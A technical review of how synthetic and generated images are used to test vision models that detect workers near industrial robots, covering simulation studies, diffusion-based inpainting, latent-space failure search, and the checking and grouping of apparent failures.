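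*Synthetic data generation for the continuous development and testing* (Schuster, Hagmanns and colleagues, 2023) presents a pipeline for a 24-ton autonomous excavator that has to recognise waste barrels. Experts first write requirements, which the team turns into scenarios with a range for each parameter. Software picks random values from these ranges to create test cases, each with a scene, a quantity to measure and a pass or fail criterion. It then converts each scene into a standard 3D file, and a game engine produces camera and lidar data from virtual sensors placed as on the real machine. A second virtual camera renders each object in its own colour to provide the labels.

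This chain lets a tester trace a failed image back to the requirement it was meant to check. The tester can also reopen a saved scene and change only the colour of a barrel. The automated step for analysing failures and choosing the next scenes was unfinished.

Virtual commissioning means checking a production system in simulation before building it. In *Virtual Commissioning of AI Vision Systems for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khan, Khan and Malik (2025) modelled a cell with a robot, a digital human and a virtual camera. They trained one detector on simulated images alone and another on simulated images plus 424 real pictures of people and robots from public sources, then tested both on images from the real cell.

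Basile, Sprute and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data*, used lidar, which measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points instead of a picture. They compared four versions of one model, each developed with 2,100 point clouds. The real point clouds came from the grounds of their institute, and the simulated ones came from the driving simulator CARLA. They tested all four versions on the same real data from a factory entrance.

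| Study | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Real barrels | Real barrels | Recognition around 80% |
| Schuster and colleagues | Real barrels and 50 synthetic data sets | Real barrels | Recognition up to 94% |
| Khan and colleagues | Simulated cell | Simulated cell | 99.5% of people detected |
| Khan and colleagues | Simulated cell | Real cell | 39.8% of people detected |
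| Khan and colleagues | Simulated cell and public pictures | Real cell | 61.2% of people detected |
| Basile and colleagues | Real point clouds | About 230 real factory point clouds | Average precision 0.10 |
| Basile and colleagues | Simulated point clouds | Same | Average precision 0.27 |
| Basile and colleagues | Half simulated, half real | Same | Average precision 0.54 |
| Basile and colleagues | 70% simulated, 30% real | Same | Average precision 0.45 |

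Schuster and colleagues illustrate the excavator figures with the detector's average score on barrels it found, which rose from 0.81 to 0.94. That average excludes the barrels the detector missed, so the excavator figures may not be detection rates, although they look like them.

The results of Khan and colleagues show the risk of training and testing a model in the same simulation. Their model missed one person in 200 in the simulated test but three in five in the real cell. The simulated score was probably also inflated because the team took frames from three short videos and added altered copies before dividing the images into training and test sets, so near-duplicates could have been in both.

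In the lidar study, models trained on simulated data did better than those trained on real data, probably because the simulated data were more varied. The real recordings came from a single viewpoint and included few crowded scenes, while the simulation included groups and people hidden behind one another. Basile and colleagues consider even their best result not good enough for industrial use. They did not test any of the models on simulated point clouds, so their study cannot show whether a simulated test would have predicted the poor results at the factory.

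## Producing test images with generative models

Rendering a worker in a stiff fire protection suit requires a 3D scan or a cloth simulation. A generative model can create an image of such a worker from a sentence, or add one to a real photograph of the robot cell, within seconds. But it doesn't supply the exact positions, distances and labels that a renderer does, so the tester needs to check every generated image before using it as a test.

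### How a diffusion model makes an image

*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) sorts image generators into four families. Diffusion models and their close relatives matter most here because nearly all the recent industrial work uses them. During training, software takes a photograph and mixes in random noise, step by step, until only noise is left. After step *t*, the image is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × *ε*,

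where *x*₀ is the photograph, *ε* is random noise and *a*ₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A neural network learns to estimate *ε* from the noisy image. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise, removes part of the estimated noise and repeats this, often a few dozen times.

A text encoder turns the user's description, or prompt, into numbers that guide each step of image generation. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, performs these steps on a compressed version of the image, a list of numbers called a latent vector. It then converts the result into pixels.

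A generative model has learned which visual patterns tend to occur together, but it does not calculate where light falls or how far away a person is. A generated shadow therefore usually looks plausible, but its direction is not based on the position of a light source.

### Three ways to use a generator

| Use | What the tester supplies | Advantage over rendering | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
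| Whole scene from text | A description | No 3D models, varied people and clothing | The cell's layout, camera position, distances, labels |
| Inpainting | A real frame, a mask, a description | Real floor, lamps and camera | Exact outline and scale of the new object |
| Editing one attribute | A real frame with a labelled person, an instruction | Almost everything stays real | Certainty that nothing else changed |

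A text prompt cannot fix a worker's position to the centimetre or reproduce the view of a particular ceiling camera. Scenes generated from text alone are therefore of little use for checking whether the arm stops in time, though they can suggest, with little effort, clothing or postures that the vision model handles badly. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) regains some control by guiding Stable Diffusion with maps of real road scenes that label each pixel by object type. For the cell, the tester could render such a map from a rough 3D model and let the generator fill in how the surfaces look.

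Inpainting replaces the pixels inside a mask and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. A tester can use it to add a person to a frame recorded while a robot arm was moving at full speed in an empty cell, creating a scene that nobody could safely stage.

Editing one attribute of an image with a generative model is the counterpart of the one-factor sweep. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents SemProbe, a free tool for this. The user masks part of a real image and picks a factor, such as gloves, from a catalogue based on the ODD. The tool edits the image, runs the detector on both versions and records the difference in results. It runs on one consumer graphics card, so pictures of employees can stay inside the plant.

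Steckhan and colleagues used generative image editing to test a model that detects hands near the blade of a panel saw. Cut-resistant gloves lowered recall, the share of hands detected, by 27 percentage points, heavy sawdust by 39, low light by 20, and motion blur by only one. They report no comparison with real sawdust or gloves, so part of each drop may come from the editing.

### Worked example: adding a worker in a fire protection suit

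Suppose a real frame from one ceiling camera shows the arm in motion and an empty floor. The tester wants to add a worker in a fire protection suit, crouching 6 metres from the camera.

The tester first makes a mask, which marks the area that the generator may change. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a suit 0.6 metres wide should measure about 100 pixels across at a distance of six metres. The tester can take the outline from a recording of a colleague crouching at the spot where the worker will appear, with the machine's arm parked. The mask must also include some floor around the worker, because the generator can't add a shadow outside it.

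The tester then describes the suit, the crouch and the overhead view in a prompt, generates several versions, and saves the random seed and settings for each. Software copies only the masked area back into the frame, so the rest of the image stays the same. If the new area looks less noisy than its surroundings, the tester adds noise to match the camera's.

The mask cannot serve as the label. In *Bootstrapping Corner Cases*, Lyhs, Hinneburg and colleagues (2025) inserted aircraft into photographs for a drone collision-avoidance system. Stable Diffusion's aircraft did not fill the mask, so a box around the whole mask could be much too large. An older kind of generator, trained on outlines of flying objects, filled the mask exactly but gave larger objects unrealistic colours. Before anyone runs the vision model on an image of the cell, somebody should draw a box around the generated worker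 or correct one that segmentation software proposes.

The same person checks whether the edit worked. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), inpainting sometimes produced no object or removed an existing one, and the researchers discarded those images by hand. The cell image should contain one complete worker in the right suit, at a believable size, with both feet on the floor and a shadow consistent with the others.

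A visible seam could also change the model's output. Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, measured seams in edited pictures of hands with the ratio

*r* = edge strength after the edit / edge strength before it,

taken along the border of each hand's labelled box. A ratio of 1 means that the edit added no edges on average. Their mean was 1.09, but a minority of images had much stronger seams, so the tester should calculate the ratio for every image. For an inserted worker, the border of the mask is the better place to measure, because the worker's own outline adds edges inside it.

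If the vision model misses the suited worker, either the suit or the editing may be the cause. To help tell which, the tester can use the same mask to insert a crouching worker in ordinary clothes as a control. If the model detects that worker but misses the suited one in most of the generated versions, the suit is the likelier cause. A similar check in *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaced objects in driving scenes with generated versions of the same objects, and an existing detector performed only slightly worse.

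The edit covers only one of the cell's three cameras, and editing each view separately would probably give the worker a different suit and posture in each. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma et al., 2025) inserts an object into a camera image and a lidar scan together, using a reference picture and a 3D box that sets the object's position and size. A similar method might work for three ceiling cameras, though the paper demonstrates it on driving scenes. Without consistent views and full sequences, inpainting can test only the vision model, not the whole system.

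### Searching for failures in a latent space

Testers use inpainting to test situations they have already thought of. Software can also search for failures by changing the latent vector from which a generator makes an image. A small change to this vector can alter the style, pose or colour of the whole image.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used one search algorithm with three types of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into latent vectors and restore them; a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones; and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion. The models under test were image classifiers, which assign a whole image to one class.

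For each starting vector, or seed, the search works as follows:

1. The generator makes an image from the seed. If the classifier already gets it wrong, the search discards the seed.
2. Random changes to the vector, called mutations, produce 25 variants.
3. The generator turns each variant into an image, and the software calculates its fitness.
4. If the lowest fitness is negative, the search stops and saves that image as a failure.
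5. Otherwise, the software keeps the ten variants with the lowest fitness, joins parts of them to make 15 new ones, mutates these and returns to step 3. It gives up after 250 rounds.

The fitness of an image *x* is

fitness(*x*) = confidence in the right class − highest confidence in any other class.

Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 9 a confidence of 0.70 for "9" and 0.20 for "4", its second choice. The fitness is the difference, 0.50. If a later variant scores 0.45 for "9" and 0.48 for "4", the fitness is −0.03 and the search has found a misclassification. When a round doesn't improve the fitness, the software doubles the size of the mutations. It also keeps every number in the vector within the range that occurred during the generator's training, because values outside it can produce unrealistic images.

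Maryam and colleagues ran the search on five tasks, with 100 seeds for each generator. They then showed the misclassified images to 364 people. Two people assessed each image, and each either chose the class they saw or marked the image as invalid. An image was valid if people recognised it as belonging to the task, and it preserved its label if they saw the original class. The table gives the results for the larger of two mutation sizes. Each cell lists the misclassified images, the valid ones among them, and the valid ones that also preserved their label.

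| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| Small pictures of animals and vehicles | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| Pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures on the three harder tasks and the fewest on digits and house numbers. In total, the search reported 1,104 misclassifications, of which 363 (about a third) were valid and preserved their label. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the count excludes images on which the two assessors disagreed. Even so, a tester who counted every reported failure would greatly overstate how often the classifier was wrong.

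Larger mutations found failures in fewer rounds and did not clearly make the images less valid. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Stable Diffusion took about two seconds per image for teddy bears and pizzas, so a full 250-round search for one seed would take more than three hours. With the larger mutations, the average teddy bear search took about seven rounds, or roughly five minutes.

For the robot cell, the fitness could be the vision model's highest score for the inserted worker minus the detection threshold. With a score of 0.96 and a threshold of 0.50, the fitness would start at 0.46, and a negative value would mean a missed detection. But the search can reach a negative value either by adding glare across the suit or by gradually turning the worker into a heap of cloth, in which case the model is right to report nobody.

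A filter can remove many such images early. *VLTest* (2026), a tool for testing models that take both images and text, first discards variants likely to change the right answer, then runs the model under test. Tighter limits on the latent vector are another option, but *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) warns that strong limits can make the images too similar and so inflate the share that looks valid. In a safety test, strong limits could also remove images of the unusual workers the tester was looking for.

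### Covering a latent space systematically

This kind of search stops at the first failure it finds near each seed, so it leaves much of the latent space untested. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, a tool that applies combinatorial coverage to the whole space. It uses the numbers in a VAE's latent vector as factors, instead of posture, clothing and light.

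For handwritten digits, the vector had nine numbers. CIT4DNN divided the range of each into 20 intervals of equal probability and chose tests with full three-way coverage of these intervals. It used 14,658 images to cover up to 672,000 combinations.

CIT4DNN can also generate rare images. In the kind of VAE it uses, few random vectors lie far from the centre. Dola and colleagues generated tests from vectors in an outer shell that contains about one random vector in 10,000. For images of digits, CIT4DNN covered all the combinations in the shell in 74 seconds, while random sampling had covered only 88 percent after an hour and 1.5 billion attempts.

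In most of the datasets, rare images exposed more faults, counted as disagreements between two models trained on the same data. The share of tests with a fault rose from 5 to 20 percent for digits and from 13 to 17 percent for runway images from a taxiing aircraft, but stayed at 6 percent for a driving simulator. This method needs no labels, but it misses every image that both models get wrong in the same way. It may also count a fault when an image is so odd that no answer is right. If images are too rare, Dola and colleagues expect them to stop resembling the training data.

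The coverage figure also differs from coverage of a written ODD. A latent number need not correspond to anything a safety engineer would recognise and may, for example, mix posture with lighting. "Rare" means rare in the generator's training data. If those data contain no fire protection suits, a test set can cover 100 percent of the latent space without including any images of them.

### Generated images in industrial studies

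Most industrial work with image generators aims to improve training. In *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios*, Acharjee, Ratul and colleagues (2025) started from 89,068 severe injury reports collected by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out 35,153 that described a preventable hazard. Another language model turned hazards into scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene, their properties and their relations, such as plastic strapping lying across a walkway. Each graph supplied a prompt for the image generator and a set of statements to check against the finished image.

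A model that answers questions about pictures checked the images and gave the four generators average scores between 0.35 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common measure of how well a picture matches its text gave all four about 0.30, so it did not show the difference between them. The experiment covered only one group of hazards, packaging debris on the floor. In some slip scenes, the language model added a "wet floor" sign, which turned an unmarked hazard into a managed one.

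Acharjee and colleagues did not train or test a hazard detector with the images. Their method of finding scenarios may be more useful to a tester than the images themselves. Testers could use robot accident reports to add entries to the cell's library of triggering conditions, and whoever inspects the images could use the statements from a scene graph as a checklist.

The work on hand detection at the panel saw includes both training and testing. Bhardwaj and colleagues used SemProbe to add accessories such as jewellery and tattoos to hands in real photographs, then compared detectors by mean average precision. The real test photographs show only bare and gloved hands.

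| Training images | All real test images | Real gloved hands | Edited test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.867 | 0.740 | 0.394 |
| Real and edited, then real again | 0.954 | 0.921 | not reported |
| Edited only | 0.715 | not reported | not reported |

Adding edited images to the training data appears to have helped, especially with gloves. However, each figure is an average of three training runs, and the gains were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

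The detector trained on real images lost 47 points on the edited images but only 13 on real gloves, so the edited set overstated the loss by a factor of 3.7. The two sets do not match exactly, because one includes accessories that are absent from the other. The labels may also have contributed to the overstatement. Bhardwaj and colleagues reused the original boxes, but points on the hands had shifted by an average of 22 percent of the hand's size. A pose counts as unchanged only if the shift is under 5 percent. Some of the measured shift may be error, since their software for locating fingers works poorly on covered hands.

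Video generation could eventually supply the continuous sequences needed to test the cell. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications*, Saraiva, Souza and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 to extend short clips of pressure gauges with new lighting, viewpoints and motion blur. They combined these frames with renders to train a detector for inspection robots, which locates the gauges but does not read them.

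A model trained on 2,500 real images alone reached a mean average precision of 0.936 on real test images. Adding 2,500 synthetic images to the training set raised this to 0.962, but adding 7,500 lowered it to 0.928. The synthetic data was used only for training, and video made up a minority of it, so the result provides little evidence about how well generated video would work as a test.

The gauge labelling method would need changes for testing. Software tracked each gauge from frame to frame and dropped labels with low confidence, and people checked a sample. This is reasonable for training, where losing a frame does little harm. In a test, tracking may fail in the frames where the object is hardest to detect, so a person should label those frames.

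### When the generator and the vision model share a blind spot

A generator can only draw on its training pictures. If they included few fire protection suits, a request for one may produce something closer to a raincoat with a hood. A vision model trained on similar pictures may detect that figure easily and still miss the real suit. It then passes the test because both models were trained on too few pictures of real suits.

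Lyhs and colleagues found that their generator blended aircraft poorly into orange skies, probably because sunsets were uncommon in its training data. They had trained the detector on the same data, so the generator was weakest in a condition that was also rare in the detector's training. Maryam and colleagues likewise trained or adapted each generator on the classifier's training set. This made the comparison between generators fair, but it limits what such a search can reveal about images missing from that set. Using separate datasets doesn't fully remove the problem, because large generators and detectors are often trained on similar public photographs.

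Software that filters the images can also miss the same cases as the vision model. The hand-finding program in Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, trained mostly on bare hands, found a hand in only 41 percent of the real test photographs. Using it to reject implausible images would have removed many photographs of real gloved hands. In the cell, an automatic filter might discard images of a crouching worker in a suit for the same reason that the vision model misses the worker.

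If the generator and the vision model share a blind spot, a passed test is less reliable than a failed one. Missing a worker in any valid image, generated or not, reveals a weakness in the model, but a model that detects every generated suit may still miss real suits that look different. The tester can reduce this risk by giving the generator reference photographs of the plant's own suit and asking someone who wears it to judge the results. Repeating the most important cases with a rendered scan of the suit and with a colleague wearing it beside the parked arm also helps.

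## Checking failures and finding what they have in common

A test run produces a list of apparent failures, images in which a label marks a person but the vision model detects no one. Some of these are not model errors. The generator may have turned the worker into a heap of cloth, or the label may be wrong. Twenty others may show the same weakness in the model. The tester has to sort the failures before the developer changes anything, and doing the quickest checks first saves time.

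| Question | Check for the robot cell | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Could the image occur within the ODD? | Compare it with the ODD's limits and the cell's geometry | Discard the image |
| Is the label right? | Someone marks every person without seeing the old label or the model's output | Correct the label and score the image again |
| Does the failure recur under small changes? | Move the worker slightly, or change the light or random seed | Record it as a single failure |
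| Do other failures share the situation? | Group the failures and test the group on new images | Record it as a single failure and look for more examples |
| Does it happen with a real camera? | Stage the scene or search recorded footage | Look for a fault in the synthetic images |

A single failure in a valid image still counts, even if no one can explain it, because the sample pass criterion allows no missed entries in the stress test set.

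### How many apparent failures are real

Baresi, Hu and colleagues measured this for generated images. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, present a tool that makes new test images from existing ones in five steps:

1. A captioning model describes the image in several sentences.
2. A language model picks out details that can change without changing the right answer. If the task is to recognise cars, it may change the weather but not the car.
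3. The language model suggests alternatives, such as "snowy" for "foggy".
4. It rewrites the whole caption, which helps to avoid contradictions such as a desert covered in snow.
5. A diffusion model draws a new image from the caption, guided by the edges in the original so that objects stay in place.

The team made five new versions of each of 25,000 photographs and ran three image classifiers on them. On average, the classifiers were wrong on 3.1 percent of the original test images and 47.0 percent of the new ones.

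The team then asked people whether the new images still showed what they were supposed to. Five people judged each image, and an answer counted if at least four agreed. The team also checked 100 altered images from SHIFT, a rendered driving dataset.

| Images checked | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|
| 300 altered photographs chosen at random | 99.7% |
| 100 altered photographs that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong | 82.7% |
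| Driving images: road preserved | 98.9% |
| Driving images: vehicles preserved | 100% |
| Driving images: pedestrians preserved | 84.6% |

About 83 of every 100 apparent failures are real, and the other 17 come from bad images. Baresi and colleagues therefore lowered their average failure rate from 47.0 to 38.9 percent.

Bad images collect among the failures because a model nearly always "fails" on them. If the worker has vanished from the picture, a good model reports nobody, and the software counts a miss. Let *b* be the share of bad images in the test set, *f*ᵇ the share of bad images that count as failures and *f*ᵛ the share of valid images on which the model really fails. The share of bad images among the failures is

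*b* × *f*ᵇ / (*b* × *f*ᵇ + (1 − *b*) × *f*ᵛ).

An unchecked list of a model's failures becomes less reliable as the model improves, because bad test images make up a larger share of it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test images are bad and 18 of these count as misses. If the model also misses the worker in 5 percent of the 980 valid images, that adds 49 misses, so 18 of the 67 apparent failures, or 27 percent, come from bad images. A better model that misses the worker in only 1 percent of the valid images has about 28 apparent failures, and 18 of them, or 64 percent, come from bad images.

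This also affects the corrected figure in *DILLEMA*, which applied ResNet18's confirmation rate to all three classifiers. ResNet152 was wrong on 42 percent of the new images, compared with 53 percent for ResNet18. If ResNet152 failed on the same bad images as ResNet18, those images would make up about 22 percent of its failures, compared with 17 percent of ResNet18's.

The two results for photographs are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 failed on 53 percent of the new images, so if 17 percent of those images were bad, at least 9 percent of all the new images were bad. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 bad images, but people found one. The team used two types of question, which may explain some of the difference. A tester should measure the share of bad images in their own test set rather than use this study's 17 percent.

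The pedestrian result matters most for a robot cell but is the least certain. It rests on 13 images, 11 of which kept their pedestrians after being altered, so the true share that keep them could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 96 percent. The driving model's errors on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points on the altered images, and some of that rise may come from images where the alteration removed the pedestrians.

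### Checking the image and the label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the permitted labels. They distinguish validity from realism, since an obviously edited image of a dog is still recognisable as a dog. A safety test needs a stricter rule, because an image of a worker floating 30 centimetres above the floor is recognisable but shows something a camera in the cell could never record.

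A script can use geometry to flag some impossible images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shoulders 0.45 metres wide measure 75 pixels at a distance of 6 metres. If a generated worker's shoulders measure 120 pixels at that distance, they would have to be 0.72 metres wide. The script can also flag feet that do not touch the floor and light levels outside the ODD.

A general realism score is a poor substitute, because Arif and colleagues found that images with equal scores could be either plausible or unrecognisable. Programs built to detect invalid images do better but still make many mistakes. Riccio and Tonella compared two of them with the judgement of 220 people and found 78 percent agreement. Both programs had learned what the classifier's training images looked like. Handwritten digits in the training set always had a black background, so the programs rejected about two thirds of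 one generator's digits, whose backgrounds were not fully black, even though people could read them easily. With a large and varied collection of photographs, the programs made the opposite mistake and accepted incoherent patchworks of familiar textures.

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a narrower check for edited driving images. Software compares the outline of the road before and after editing and discards the image if the two differ too much. Measured against human votes, the check let through 3 of 23 invalid images and discarded 16 of 64 valid ones. A similar check on a worker's outline could pick out suspicious images for people to review first. It should not discard images automatically, because the valid ones it rejects may include the unusual postures the tester wanted.

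A person should therefore look at every apparent failure. Manual checking is hard to scale, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) note in *DiffGAN*, but the list of failures is usually much shorter than the test set. The tester should also check a random sample of the images the model passed, because those can be invalid too. Dola (2021) showed in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that invalid images can inflate coverage figures. For example, if the only image of a crouching worker in a suit turns out to be invalid, the test set does not cover that combination.

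Labels need checking even on real photographs. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used datasets and found that missing labels were the most common error. In Cityscapes, 11.1 percent of the visible objects had no label. In KITTI, 41.5 percent had none, partly because its makers had deliberately left some regions out. Labels were most often missing for small, crowded and partly hidden objects.

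A missing label does more harm in a safety test than a wrong one, because if the annotator and the vision model both miss a worker, the failure is never listed. The model's false alarms are a good place to look for missing labels, since some of them will be correct detections of people the annotator missed.

Penquitt and colleagues also found that annotators in some datasets tended to accept labels proposed by the software, so the person checking the cell's images should draw boxes on an unlabelled copy before comparing them with the label. *VLTest* uses a similar order with an automatic judge, a model that takes images and text. The judge first checks whether the altered input still has the expected answer, and only then receives the output of the model under test. It confirmed 81.7 percent of the apparent failures, close to the figure in *DILLEMA*, although the tasks differ. People agreed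 with 88.8 to 94.6 percent of a sample of its confirmations. Such a judge could do the first check, but up to one in nine of the failures it confirmed would be wrong.

### Repeating the failure

The tester next repeats each valid failure with small changes. In a rendered scene, the tester could move the worker five centimetres, turn them a few degrees and change the light slightly. For a generated image, the tester uses new random seeds. In *DILLEMA*, all five versions failed for 33 percent of the photographs and none failed for 25 percent. For the remaining 42 percent, the result varied between versions, so testing only one generated image would have been unreliable.

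If the model detects a missed worker once they move five centimetres, the miss will probably last only a few frames, but if it keeps missing them across half a metre, the arm may not stop in time.

*VLTest* uses two controls to help find the cause of a failure. It first passes the unaltered image through the generator and continues only if the model still gives the right answer, which rules out damage from the generator itself. It also tests each alteration alone before attributing a failure to a combination. If the model misses a crouching worker in glare, the tester would compare four images: an upright worker without glare, the crouch alone, the glare alone, and both together. The combination explains the miss only if the model detects the worker in the first three. These checks rejected 22.5 percent of the apparent combined failures in *VLTest*, mostly because the combined input itself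 was not valid.

Testing rendered scenes in a second renderer is another inexpensive control. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compared a pedestrian detection system's results in two commercial driving simulators. In 45 scenarios, the system missed the pedestrian in one simulator but detected them in the other. A failure that appears in both renderers is less likely to be an artefact of either.

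### Grouping failures into failure modes

A failure mode is a describable kind of situation in which the vision model fails repeatedly. A developer who knows that the model fails on "workers bending down with their backs to the camera" has a better idea of what to photograph than one who knows only that it failed on image 4,117.

With rendered images, the tester can use the saved scene settings to compare the miss rate for each posture, light level and share of the body hidden. Software can also learn rules from these settings. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes a way to learn rules of the form "if these values together exceed this limit, the test fails". An expert then decides whether a rule describes a fault in the system or a "spurious" failure, caused by an impossible input or an unstated assumption. In the robot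 cell, a rule might show that most misses occur below 150 lux. The cell's ODD ends at 200 lux, so those images don't belong in the test, but the finding is a good reason to check that the light sensor stops the arm.

Saved settings only help with properties that somebody thought to vary. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proposes a method that starts from hypotheses, in ordinary language, about when a detector might fail. Given a description of the task, a language model lists situations that might cause failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model describes regions of the test images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.

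The software then checks each hypothesis against every object in the images, whether the detector found it, missed it or reported it falsely. A vision-language model looks at the marked region and answers whether the description fits. Its internal scores for "yes" and "no", *z*ʸ and *z*ⁿ, give a matching score between 0 and 1:

*c* = exp(*z*ʸ) / (exp(*z*ʸ) + exp(*z*ⁿ)).

If *z*ʸ is 2 and *z*ⁿ is 0, the score is 0.88.

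The last step is a statistical test of the hypothesis. If bending causes misses, the model should miss people more often the more closely the description "bending down" matches them. The software takes all objects with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. For example, if the miss rate rises from 10 percent at a score of 0.6 to 40 percent at 0.9, the slope is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0, so the software keeps the hypothesis.

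To measure how well this works, three computer vision experts defined 21 failure modes of object detectors in more than 12,000 images, and annotators marked examples of each. The main comparison was with HiBug2, which tags objects and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Precision at 10 is the share of correct examples among the ten that a method ranks highest for a failure mode.

| Measure | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
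|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10, all failures | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Precision at 10, missed objects | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Precision at 10, false alarms | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions produced | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of descriptions that match an expert's failure mode | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Share of the experts' failure modes found | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The difference in the number of descriptions may matter most in practice, because an engineer can read 102 in a morning. Sentences can also express relations that tags lose. For example, "bicycle partially occluded by a person" specifies what hides the bicycle, which the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" leave out. The language model's general knowledge contributed more than the images did. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the images alone. A tester could add entries from the CV-HAZOP checklist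 as a third source.

The benchmark is easier than a factory because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined failure modes with the correct answer, so the software did not have to separate patterns from unrelated errors. The steepest of many lines, some fitted to only a handful of objects, could also easily have a slope above 0.2 by chance. The tester should therefore make new images for each surviving hypothesis, for example 30 of workers bending down and 30 of the same workers upright, and compare the misses.

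A rejected hypothesis may still be true. The software rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, but it had too few examples to decide on "cars occluded severely by trees". In the cell, a hypothesis with too few examples needs more test images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method will find a failure mode that barely appears in the test images.

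### Starting from known types of defect

Grouping starts from failures that have already happened. Software testers also start from mistakes that programmers are known to make, such as dividing by zero. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this approach to learned models. The tester picks a type of defect, such as sensitivity to noise or a condition missing from the test set, and a way to measure it. If the measurement falls short of its target, the tester adds images, runs the model and keeps the images that lower its performance. The tester then repeats the process with another type of defect.

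Sahu and Carlan tried this on two models. The first recognised stop signs and missed 3.33 percent of them on a test set that contained no snow. When they added artificial snow, it missed 32.6 percent. The second marked railway tracks in images. Its test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labelled conditions, but fog was not among the labels. When they added artificial fog, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent.

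For the robot cell, the list of defects could come from the library of triggering conditions and from failures of earlier detectors. With this list, the tester has something to look for before the new model fails.

Keeping images because they lower performance is risky, however, since bad images also make the model fail and so tend to be kept. In one experiment, Sahu and Carlan altered images to produce combinations of neuron activity that the test set lacked, and the model missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs. A rate that high may be due more to the images than to the model. They advise checking whether artificially created defects could occur in the ODD, and it is best to do this before using performance to choose images.

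### Confirming a failure mode with a real camera

A failure mode found in synthetic images may not occur in the real cell. The most direct test is to rebuild the scene there with the machine stopped. Someone parks the arm in its position from the synthetic image and locks off its power. A colleague then stands in for the synthetic person at the marked spot, with the same posture and clothing, while all three cameras record. As a control, the colleague repeats the scene upright and in ordinary clothes.

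No published study seems to have rebuilt rendered scenes in a real industrial robot cell. The closest example comes from BMW. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested a system that describes the inside of a car. The team rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle with three people, a suitcase, a phone and a baby doll. This took up to six hours, or about seven minutes per scene, so staging a few dozen scenes is practical.

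The system's answers for the rendered and real scenes agreed in 89 percent of comparisons. This figure doesn't show how many failures recurred, because the sample mixed passed and failed tests and each scene involved up to a dozen details, most of them easy. If 10 of 100 comparisons were failures in the render, none of those recurred in the real scenes, and the other 90 comparisons agreed, agreement would still be 90 percent. A tester who wants to confirm failures should report them separately.

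Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulation results for a self-driving car on a closed track. The car turned right while a pedestrian, replaced by a dummy on the track, hesitated on the road. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were also safe on the track.

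A mannequin serves the same purpose in the robot cell when the failure depends on a moving arm. Everyone stays outside the cell, behind the working light barriers, while the arm moves past the mannequin. The tester should first check that the vision model detects the mannequin upright and in ordinary clothes, because otherwise a miss may only show that the model doesn't recognize mannequins as people. A mannequin also stands completely still, so it is hard for the motion detector to pick up and a poor imitation of someone walking.

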